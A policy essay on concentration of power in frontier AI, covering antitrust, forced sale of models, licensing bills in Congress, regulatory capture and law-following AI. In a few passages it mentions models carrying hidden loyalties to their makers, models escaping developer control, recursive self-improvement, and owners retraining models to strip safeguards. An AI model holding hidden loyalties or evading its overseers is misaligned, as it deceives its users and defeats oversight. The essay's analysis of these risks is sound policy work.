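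These duties suit ordinary software better than frontier AI. Many customers can already switch between models fairly easily, and being able to move to another cloud helps only if that cloud has spare chips. The duties would also come late if they started only after customers were locked in. According to PYMNTS, Wheeler has warned that AI companies are repeating an old pattern of using openness to grow and then closing their systems.

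A stronger rule would require owners of compute to serve everyone on the same terms, as railways and telephone companies had to. Courts rarely impose this on their own. EU law has traditionally required access only if a rival could not do business without the facility, although in 2025 the EU's highest court relaxed this test for platforms built for outsiders to use, which might cover a cloud. Equal prices also do little to constrain a company that rents to itself. If Google charged Google DeepMind and Anthropic the same high price, Anthropic would lose money, while Google DeepMind's payments would stay within Google. When there are too few chips, equal terms still let the richest customer buy most of them. A regulator would have to ration compute to change that, which would make the regulator very powerful.

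### What a market share misses

Google's case shows that market power and AI capability can differ widely. Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, but the CMA found it a distant third in British cloud services. One reason is that Google uses so many of its chips itself, and those chips do not count towards its share of sales.

A model that nobody outside the company can buy is the extreme case. Its developer might have a third of the market for AI services, charge fair prices and sign no exclusive contracts, while this model did more useful work than all its rivals' models combined. Competition authorities can consider competition in research as well as sales, as they have when reviewing mergers of drug companies, but without a merger they would need to find some unlawful conduct. American law does not generally oblige a company to sell what it invents. A monopolist takes a greater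 legal risk by ending sales to a rival than by never selling to it, so a cautious company has a reason not to start selling.

Rules written specifically for AI often have the same gap. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that the EU's AI Act and similar laws focus on how people use a finished system, after the developer has made the important choices, and give little attention to the concentration of power further up the supply chain.

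### Making companies sell what they use

Cotra's proposal closes the gap by requiring that any model a company uses internally also be on sale to anyone, with a third party checking compliance. She is wary of the more obvious remedy, keeping several companies at the same level, because it would be hard to engineer and a tighter race would leave less time for safety. She does not specify the terms of sale, though, and most of the proposal's effect would depend on them.

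The law would first have to define what counts as using a model, because developers constantly test unfinished models and it would be absurd to put every one on the market. A workable rule might apply once a model starts doing real research or programming for the company, above some amount of compute.

Then there is the price. A company could obey the rule by charging a million dollars a page. A regulator could cap the price at the cost of running the model plus a margin, but at that price customers would probably want more than the company could supply, so the rule would also have to say how much it must sell. If a company has a share c of the world's compute and a model q times as productive as everyone else's, and outsiders buy a fraction x of its capacity, its own share of all useful work is

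(1 − x) × qc / (qc + 1 − c).

For a company with a quarter of the compute, this gives:

| Productivity of the best model (q) | Nothing sold | A quarter sold | Half sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the others' | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 10 times | 77% | 58% | 38% |
| 30 times | 91% | 68% | 45% |

Selling half keeps the company below the majority threshold however good its model is, because the fraction on the right of the formula cannot exceed 1. A duty only to offer the model does not guarantee this. Even a duty to sell half works only if the buyers are independent of the seller and the seller cannot cut them off in a crisis.

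Limits on use could also make a sharing rule ineffective. Developers commonly forbid customers to use a model's output to build competing models, and AI research is the use that matters most for the balance of power. Lawmakers would have to override those terms and decide whether a company may sell a version that refuses tasks the company's own staff can have the model do.

An inspector could check that the public model has the same parameters as the one used internally. That would not reveal whether the company gives outsiders less computing time per question, so the inspector would also need to test both versions on the same kinds of task. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 50 to 45 per cent would require about 1,600 tasks for each version, which is affordable. Finding a model the company has not declared is harder, and would probably require records of what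 its data centres are running. METR's three months inside Anthropic suggest that a company can admit outside examiners, but Anthropic admitted them voluntarily and then redacted much of what they found.

The rule is hardest to apply to models that are too dangerous to sell. Anthropic's Project Glasswing would have broken a strict version of it, since only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview. Exempting dangerous models would exempt the most powerful ones. The alternative is to bar a company from using a model until it can safely sell it. When the US government suspended foreigners' access to Fable 5 in June, such a rule would have stopped Anthropic's own researchers from using it as well. The company would then have had as much reason as its customers to want the fault fixed quickly, but it might also have had a reason to play down the danger. The rule could also delay safety research,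 since a model can be useful for that long before it is fit for the public. A compromise would be to allow internal use for safety work only, but inspectors would find this very hard to police.

Rivals would distil any model on sale. This would partly help the balance of power, but it would also reduce the reward for building the model. The leader would still keep some advantage. If the law let it use each model for a month before selling it, and capability doubled every month, its internal model would always be twice as productive as the one on sale. If everyone else used the model on sale, a leader with a quarter of the compute would do 40 per cent of all useful work.

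Cotra's second requirement is that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. The requirement to sell depends on this one, because if a model had a hidden loyalty to its maker, forcing the maker to sell it would bring that loyalty into every customer's business.

### Buterin's forced diffusion

Vitalik Buterin wants to spread the knowledge behind a product as well as its use, and one policy he proposes is a ban on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival for some time after they leave. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce these agreements since the nineteenth century. The FTC tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court struck the rule down and the agency dropped its appeal a year later. Britain still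 allows them, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind bound some staff there to non-competes of up to a year. If AI capability doubles every six months, it will have doubled twice before someone bound for a year can use what they know at a rival.

There is decent evidence that non-compete agreements reduce movement between employers. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old statute. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) found that inventors there then changed jobs about 8 per cent less than inventors in comparable states. But a ban would mostly help companies that can afford to hire the people who leave. California's ban has probably helped its leading laboratories keep up with one another, but they are still far ahead of everyone else.

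Buterin also suggests a tax that rises with how proprietary a product is, with no tax for a company that shares its technology. Someone would have to score each product, and every developer would lobby over its score. Kimi K3, for example, would fall somewhere in the middle, because its parameters are public but its training data are not, and its licence restricts large hosting companies. A tax on sales would also miss models that a company uses only internally. To reach those, the government would have to tax the compute that runs them.

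A Harberger tax, named after the economist Arnold Harberger, would avoid the scoring. The owner declares what a piece of technology is worth, pays tax on that value every year, and must sell at the declared price to anyone who offers it. This gives the owner a reason to declare an accurate value, since a high one raises the tax and a low one risks a sale for less than the technology is worth. The problem with using it for AI is that the most likely buyers are the other giant companies.

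Buterin's third policy is interoperability without the incumbent's permission, meaning that anyone may build a product that plugs into an existing one. This avoids standards negotiations, which the incumbent can drag out. It is legally risky at present. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over a software agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. For AI models, the nearest equivalent may be distillation, so a government that adopted the policy would have to decide whether to protect distillation.

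None of the three policies redistributes chips.

### What forced licensing did to innovation

The usual objection to all forced sharing is that companies will invest less if they must share the results. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, cite the US Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision, where Justice Antonin Scalia made this argument about network industries. He thought rivals might invest less too, since they could rely on the monopolist's facilities. Jamison (2026), in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, calls the familiar warning that a few dominant firms will stifle AI innovation "mostly wrong".

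The best-studied case is the 1956 settlement between the US government and the telephone monopoly AT&T. AT&T had to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents, including those on the transistor, free of charge, and later ones for a reasonable fee. Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) compared later patents that built on AT&T's with patents that built on similar inventions by others. They found that innovation rose and stayed higher for a long time outside telecommunications, but they found no effect within it, where AT&T still controlled the network and could keep competitors out.

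The result applies closely to AI. Access to a model could do a lot for medicine or engineering without creating a new frontier developer, because the leaders would still control the compute that a competitor needs.

The United States also forced sharing during the First World War, when it let American firms use German-owned patents. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena (2012) found that American invention rose by about 20 per cent in the affected branches of chemistry. But AT&T and the German firms had made their inventions before anyone ordered them to share, so neither case shows how much a company would invest if it knew in advance that it would have to share. Europe's telephone industry provides better evidence on that question, because regulators made incumbents rent their lines to competitors year after year. Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller (2012) studied more than 70 operators in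 20 countries and found that stricter access rules were associated with less investment.

Cotra's rule would impose an ongoing duty, so it would probably reduce investment somewhat. How bad that is depends on one's view of the current pace of AI development. In Gan's model, the prize for being first is a main cause of dangerous haste, so a smaller prize makes everyone safer. The lost investment is more serious if only one country adopts the rule.

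### When cooperation on safety looks like a cartel

Competition law can also hinder safety efforts. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis broadly agreed in public the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress, which would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

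The plaintiffs object to a private agreement to slow down, but not to each company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. As evidence of an agreement, they cite the public exchange and a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This might not be enough, because under American law competitors who act alike have not necessarily agreed to anything, and a chief executive who welcomes a rival's essay has promised very little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can even sustain a pause by watching each other, without any agreement. Coordination with dates and limits that each company can check would be much more useful for safety, but also much easier to attack in court.

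Amodei, who had foreseen the problem, asked the government to mediate between the laboratories or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) had already backed a bill in August to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to put an exemption into defence legislation.

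Most of the reaction in Washington was hostile. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal view, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the two together would protect incumbents from challengers. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, rather than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they too propose a way to structure safety talks.

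Lawyers mostly see less need for an exemption than Amodei does. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks that existing procedures already allow a good deal of joint safety work. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation in advance, saying that the developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public themselves.

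In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that a ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. One expert reads the decision as arguably preventing courts from weighing safety against lost competition, in which case an agreement to slow AI could be illegal even if it prevented a catastrophe. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted in July that the antitrust agencies are revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000. The agencies could use the revision to address this issue.

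Guidance has a weakness that the experts' answers do not address. In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies what it plans to do, but the letter does not stop private citizens from suing, as they did in the September case. Only a statute could reliably prevent such suits, either by exempting the talks or by setting the limits itself so that the companies would not need to agree on them.

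Competition law can also stop weaker companies from joining forces against the strongest, which needs no antitrust exemption to grow on its own. In the earlier example of four actors with 45, 20, 20 and 15 per cent, if the three smaller ones pooled their research, an antitrust authority might treat them as a cartel with 55 per cent. Antitrust law could also stop journalists, researchers and other producers of information from bargaining jointly with AI companies over training data, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments for safe harbours that would allow it.

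### What a bust would do

Concentration could also rise suddenly if investors lost faith in AI. Wheeler (November 2026) warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a collapse like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Tiarsmith (2026) recounts in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* how the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 bankrupted more than a hundred American railways and started a five-year depression. After another crash in 1893, bankers led by J. P. Morgan merged many of the survivors, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's track.

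Merger law is most lenient in a crash. American authorities may allow an otherwise illegal takeover if the target would fail anyway and no less harmful buyer exists. If Google bought Anthropic on those grounds, its share of the five leading developers' compute would rise from 26 to 45 per cent, or to 54 per cent if it bought OpenAI instead. Compute could also become more concentrated without a merger. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped paying for the chips it rents, the capacity would return to the cloud companies, and authorities would have no deal to review.

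A crash might also help smaller actors by making chips cheap. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* casts doubt on this, finding that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms are missing this time. It identifies open-weight models as a possible exception, since they would remain available to everyone after their developers had gone out of business.

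Governments could prepare by deciding now who may buy a failing developer, and by requiring its staff, models and computing contracts to go to several buyers. Companies will also ask them for bailouts. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Scherer argues that governments should refuse because a bailout would make others pay for the companies' gamble. However, refusing would concentrate power further if the independent developers fail while Google, Microsoft and Amazon have enough cash to survive.

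## Licensing, testing and limits on frontier development

Competition authorities need a market, a merger or some misconduct before they can act against a powerful AI company, but safety regulators can act without any of these. A government can require tests of a model that nobody has sold, or limit how fast all developers may go, whatever their market shares. Such rules are usually meant to prevent accidents and weapons, but they also affect who is ahead. They can hold the leader back while others catch up, or keep challengers out. The officials who apply them may also gain more power than any company.

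### What different limits do to a lead

In the earlier model of a leader and four equal rivals, the leader has more than half of the total capability when its lead is longer than two doubling times. A speed limit for everyone leaves the lead in months unchanged but keeps the doubling time long, so the same lead gives a smaller advantage in capability. If the leader is three months ahead, the regulator has to keep the doubling time at six weeks or longer to prevent the leader from passing half.

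A fixed ceiling has a stronger effect. The leader stops at the ceiling, the rivals reach it some months later, and each of the five then has a fifth of the total. But when the government lifts the ceiling, all five start level, and a close race is the most dangerous kind in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

A rule that applies only to public release may strengthen the leading company, because it can keep using its new model internally while it waits for approval. If capability doubles every month and approval takes three months, the model available to customers is always an eighth as capable as the one the company uses internally. Whether a law covers internal use may therefore matter more for the balance of power than how strict its tests are.

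### Four proposals in Congress

Four major proposals were under consideration in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

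Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers by size. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the tiers in the July version, with money counted over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
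| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also retain a licensed verifier, who may see unredacted records at any time |

The five leading developers are probably all in the top tier, because the bill also counts affiliates' money. If a verifier finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving a weapon, a serious crime by the AI or a loss of control. A model whose only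 danger is that it gives its owner more capability than everyone else combined would not meet this definition. The November revision comes closer to addressing that danger. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that trains a more powerful successor by itself.

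Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act a day earlier. It is the strictest of the three, and the only one with a Republican sponsor. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim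 and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

This is the only provision in the three bills that could directly implement the speed limit in the model. But while the Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's models will be eight times as capable by then.

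*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). As that title indicates, Reason thinks the definition would cover existing systems. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

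| Proposal | Who decides | What a developer needs in order to proceed | Likely effect on the number of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, on reports from private verifiers | No permission, unless there is an emergency order | Small |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator, using private verifiers | Approval before release | Fewer if approval is slow |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary and CAISI, with their own evaluators | Tests before internal use and release, and growth within any set limits | Leaders stay closer together, but liability may deter entrants |
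| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the ban itself, and a new department | To stay below the prohibited level | None above that level in the United States |

The last column is a judgement based on the main provisions, and the details could change it. Under liability rules, for example, a small developer may ignore the risk of causing a billion dollars of damage because it cannot pay that much and would go bankrupt instead. If lawmakers prevent this by requiring insurance, the premium may keep small developers out of the market.

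### The pacing letter and the White House commitments

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

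Someone has to build those tools before regulators can use them. A regulator cannot enforce a doubling time without measuring capability, and benchmark scores do not combine into a quantity that doubles. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a response to the letter, would therefore have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own. The simplest substitute is to limit inputs such as compute, which inspectors can count. But a compute limit slows progress less and less as algorithms improve, and it does nothing to reduce a lead that comes from better algorithms.

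The letter's signatories include people at leading companies, even though a pace that applied to everyone would take away those companies' chance to pull far ahead of their rivals. This is some evidence against the view that companies want regulation only to keep others out. But a shared speed limit would also preserve the current order, since a challenger could never go faster than the leader. A law that aims at balance would have to let those behind go faster until they catch up, though this would make the race closer.

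While Congress debates, the White House relies mostly on informal pressure. AI developers signed voluntary commitments there in September 2026. In October the administration set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting, the group commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

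A company can abandon a voluntary commitment without breaking the law, but since the directive against Fable 5, companies have known how quickly the government can take a product off the market. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The informal version is faster, which is an advantage when most of the SAFE AI Act would take a year and a half to start. But a company with no deadline for an answer and no court to appeal to depends on the goodwill of officials, which large companies are better placed to win.

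### Whether rules protect the largest companies

The usual argument that regulation entrenches incumbents starts with fixed costs. Suppose that complying with a law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.03 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $68 billion. For a company with $50 million, it is 40 per cent, which would probably put it out of business or stop anyone from founding it.

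Exemptions can remove most of this difference. If small developers only have to publish a report that costs $200,000, the company with $50 million pays 0.4 per cent of its revenue. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, this company would avoid the framework and the yearly audit unless it had also spent $1 billion on AI development in three years. If it had, the $20 million compliance cost would still be 40 per cent of its revenue, but only about 6 per cent of its average yearly spending on development, so the investors funding that development could also pay for compliance.

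Delay costs frontier developers far more than paperwork. A challenger that spends $10 billion on development over three years spends about $830 million during a three-month wait for approval, over 40 times the assumed compliance cost. An established company can sell its previous model while it waits, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

The delay caused by testing depends on the regulator's staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this point about a proposal for mandatory testing, which would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. If five developers each submit six models a year and the agency can test 20, ten models will be in the queue after a year and the next one will have to wait six months. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent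 than a new industry of private assessors. This would need a larger budget, but the sum would be small compared with what one developer spends on chips.

The best evidence from another field concerns the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the law took effect in May 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it persisted in advertising. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third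 of them and halved the number of new ones.

In Johnson's study, the pressure on small suppliers came through their customers, who presumably thought a famous supplier was less likely to get them into trouble. The same could happen in AI. If a bank's lawyers prefer models that a licensed verifier has examined, a small developer exempt from verification may have to pay for it anyway. But the GDPR covered millions of businesses, including very small ones, whereas the heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act fall on perhaps half a dozen of the world's richest companies.

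Medicines are a closer comparison, because a company needs approval for each product. After the United States tightened drug approval in 1962, according to Lacy Glenn Thomas (1990), research productivity fell far more at small companies than at large ones, and the largest gained enough sales from weaker competition to make up for their losses. The MONITOR Act could likewise hurt small developers more than large ones. However, drug trials take years and account for a large share of development costs, while testing a model takes weeks or months and costs little compared with training it.

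Aviation, the model for Amodei's proposal, gives evidence for both sides. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' routes and prices, allowed no new major airline to start between 1938 and deregulation in 1978. Many new airlines then appeared while the Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft and airlines as safe, so safety licensing can coexist with new competitors. An AI regulator should not have the old board's power to exclude a company because it thinks there are already enough.

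### What thresholds miss

One problem with exemptions is that companies may stay small to keep them. In France, where many labour rules apply from 50 employees, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms just below that size. A few developers might likewise hold their spending to $9.9 billion, though the rewards for building the best model are probably large enough to make this rare.

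Both upper tiers of the July FRONTIER Act require revenue as well as spending, which is a bigger problem for the balance of power. A developer that raised $20 billion from investors, sold nothing and kept its model for its own use would fall only in the bottom tier, so it would need no yearly audit or verifier. Spending alone would be a better test. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier draft required $50 million of revenue even for the bottom tier, so the July bill was an improvement.

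The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may also miss important models. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 15 trillion tokens, as assumed earlier, the training took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Mythos 5 in hacking tests. As algorithms improve, dangerous capabilities will keep becoming possible below any fixed threshold. Yet *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July version let the responsible official only raise the threshold, not lower it. This protects small developers from a regulator who wants to expand, but unless Congress amended the law, it would gradually stop covering the capabilities it exists to control.

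### Capture by industry

Large companies can also shape the rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to gain control of the agencies that regulate them, because each company has a lot at stake while the benefits to everyone else are small and spread out.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress and that Politico obtained in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said it had openly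 advocated these "sensible policies" since June.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft. One legitimate purpose of a high bar for government action is to make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, and Anthropic had recently faced a supply-chain designation and the Fable 5 directive. Here the company's interests partly coincide with maintaining a balance of power.

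Industry money has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that aims to discourage regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so its contribution fits the theory that regulation hurts newcomers, but Brockman's does not, because OpenAI should be one of the main beneficiaries if rules protect incumbents. The fund reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, by which time groups that favour safety rules had become a major source of campaign money.

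Testing is also open to capture. Under the FRONTIER Act each very large developer retains its own verifier, and Anthropic's draft lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results. That condition doesn't cover the strongest incentive, the hope of being hired again. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories then polluted less.

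Congress could copy this almost exactly by charging developers a fee and assigning the verifiers itself or through an agency. The July FRONTIER Act does less, requiring the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. There may also be too few qualified verifiers to choose from by lot, especially if most used to work for the companies they would inspect.

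### When the state becomes the dominant actor

A regulator that is independent of industry can still be dangerous, because if it can block any model, it can decide which company has the best one. In the model with five equal developers, suppose the government approves one company's models at once and delays the other four companies' models, and that companies need approval even for internal use. If capability doubles every month, a delay of just over two months gives the favoured company more than half of all capability. Officials could cause that delay by asking for more tests, without seizing anything or banning anyone.

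This creates a dilemma over whether to regulate companies' internal use of their models. If the rules exempt internal use, a leader can have sole use of a powerful model while it waits for approval to release it, but if they cover internal use, the regulator can control the pace of every rival's research. Government evaluators inside the companies would also learn about every unreleased model, which no company can do. That knowledge would be very valuable to the president's staff or a favoured competitor if it reached them.

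The risk is greatest if the executive and the leading company want the same thing. The company gets fast approvals while its competitors are slowed down, and the executive gets early or exclusive access to the strongest AI. This arrangement might not look like a coup at first, but it would combine a government's force with a company's technology. Most of the risk of extreme concentration that nonplus estimates involves heads of government.

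All three regulatory bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose Secretary the president can dismiss. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary also appoints the official who licenses verifiers and writes the rules. By Madison's standard, officials who might have to restrain the executive's own AI programme should not depend on the executive for their jobs.

The July bill also makes its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that Anthropic's draft gives the Commerce Department similar exclusive authority. An exclusive procedure protects companies from improvised orders like the one in June. But if the Secretary is protecting a friendly company, no other federal agency can restrict its model on those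 grounds.

State laws are a backup to federal regulation, which is a good reason for Congress to leave them in force. In November California published its own proposals, which include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the laboratories. Most leading developers have their headquarters there, so California could act even if the federal government refused to. The drawback is that developers may have to meet overlapping requirements. If ten states each impose a different $20 million procedure, the fixed cost is $200 million, and exemptions for small developers become much more important.

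### Orders that expire

The July FRONTIER Act puts time limits on its emergency powers. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The Secretary must lift an order early if the risk has passed, and must justify it at a hearing if the developer requests one. The developer can also go to a federal court in Washington, and Congress receives a copy of every order.

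These rules restrain a hostile official reasonably well, because someone else eventually examines the evidence. They do little to stop an official from protecting a friend by never issuing an order. The bill offers court review only to a developer that receives an order, so a rival or a worried citizen could not use it to challenge the Secretary's inaction. It would help if the Secretary had to publish a reason for not acting whenever a verifier reports an imminent risk.

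Renewal can also become routine. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Presidents have extended the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since. Congress can end an emergency by resolution, but the president can veto it. A government power over AI would be safer if it lapsed unless Congress voted to keep it.

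Even this protects people only while the legislature is free. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then parliament contained only his supporters, and it renewed the act.

### Strong AI for courts, legislatures and the opposition

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing advanced AI with several independent bodies so that no small group has exclusive use of it. A legislature could use it to check what an agency's systems are doing, a court to examine technical evidence, and an opposition party to search thousands of pages of records for illegal orders. Without this access, they might face an executive whose AI prepares arguments and actions faster than people can review them.

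The United States has let this kind of expertise decline before. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical questions since the 1970s, and then relied more on agencies and companies for that advice.

How an institution gets access to AI matters as much as how good the model is. If a court rents its AI from the company that supplies the executive, the company and the executive could quietly give the court a weaker version or cut it off during a dispute. A server that can run Kimi K3 costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which every parliament and supreme court could afford, so each could keep an open model on its own machines as a reserve. That model would be weaker than the executive's best one, and the executive would still have far more compute. But checking whether an order is illegal may take less capability than planning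 a seizure of power, and a modest system is useful in a crisis if nobody else can switch it off.

The opposition is the hardest case because a governing majority controls the budget and has an incentive to underfund its opponents. A fixed entitlement for each party, based on its seats or votes and protected from yearly budget decisions, would be harder to abuse. But it would leave out movements that have no seats, which may be the ones that matter in a country that is losing its democracy. AI access also does not help an institution that has no legal right to see the documents it needs.

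### AI that obeys the law

As another safeguard, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from their owners. They are especially concerned about governments replacing officials with agents that obey any order. Human soldiers and clerks sometimes refuse to take part in crimes, and law-following AI would preserve some of that check once their jobs are automated. Cotra would also require companies to train their models this way.

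Training can already make a model decline some requests, as ordinary refusals show. Getting it to refuse illegal requests is much harder, because it has to decide what the law is. Statutes conflict, courts disagree, and a government can find a lawyer who considers its plan legal. If the AI accepts the executive's interpretation, the safeguard does almost nothing to restrain the executive. If it relies on its own, it becomes in effect a judge whom nobody appointed. A sensible compromise is for the AI to follow court rulings and to refuse irreversible or violent actions while their legality is in serious doubt. But someone who wanted to misuse the AI would then try to control the courts first.

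The owner of a law-following AI model may retrain it to remove the safeguard, as many users of open models have done. Inspectors would have to confirm which version is running on military and police systems, with enough access to notice a change. They would also have to check for hidden loyalties, and the methods for finding these do not yet work reliably. Law-following AI therefore depends on outside audits, and auditors chosen by the executive would not be enough.

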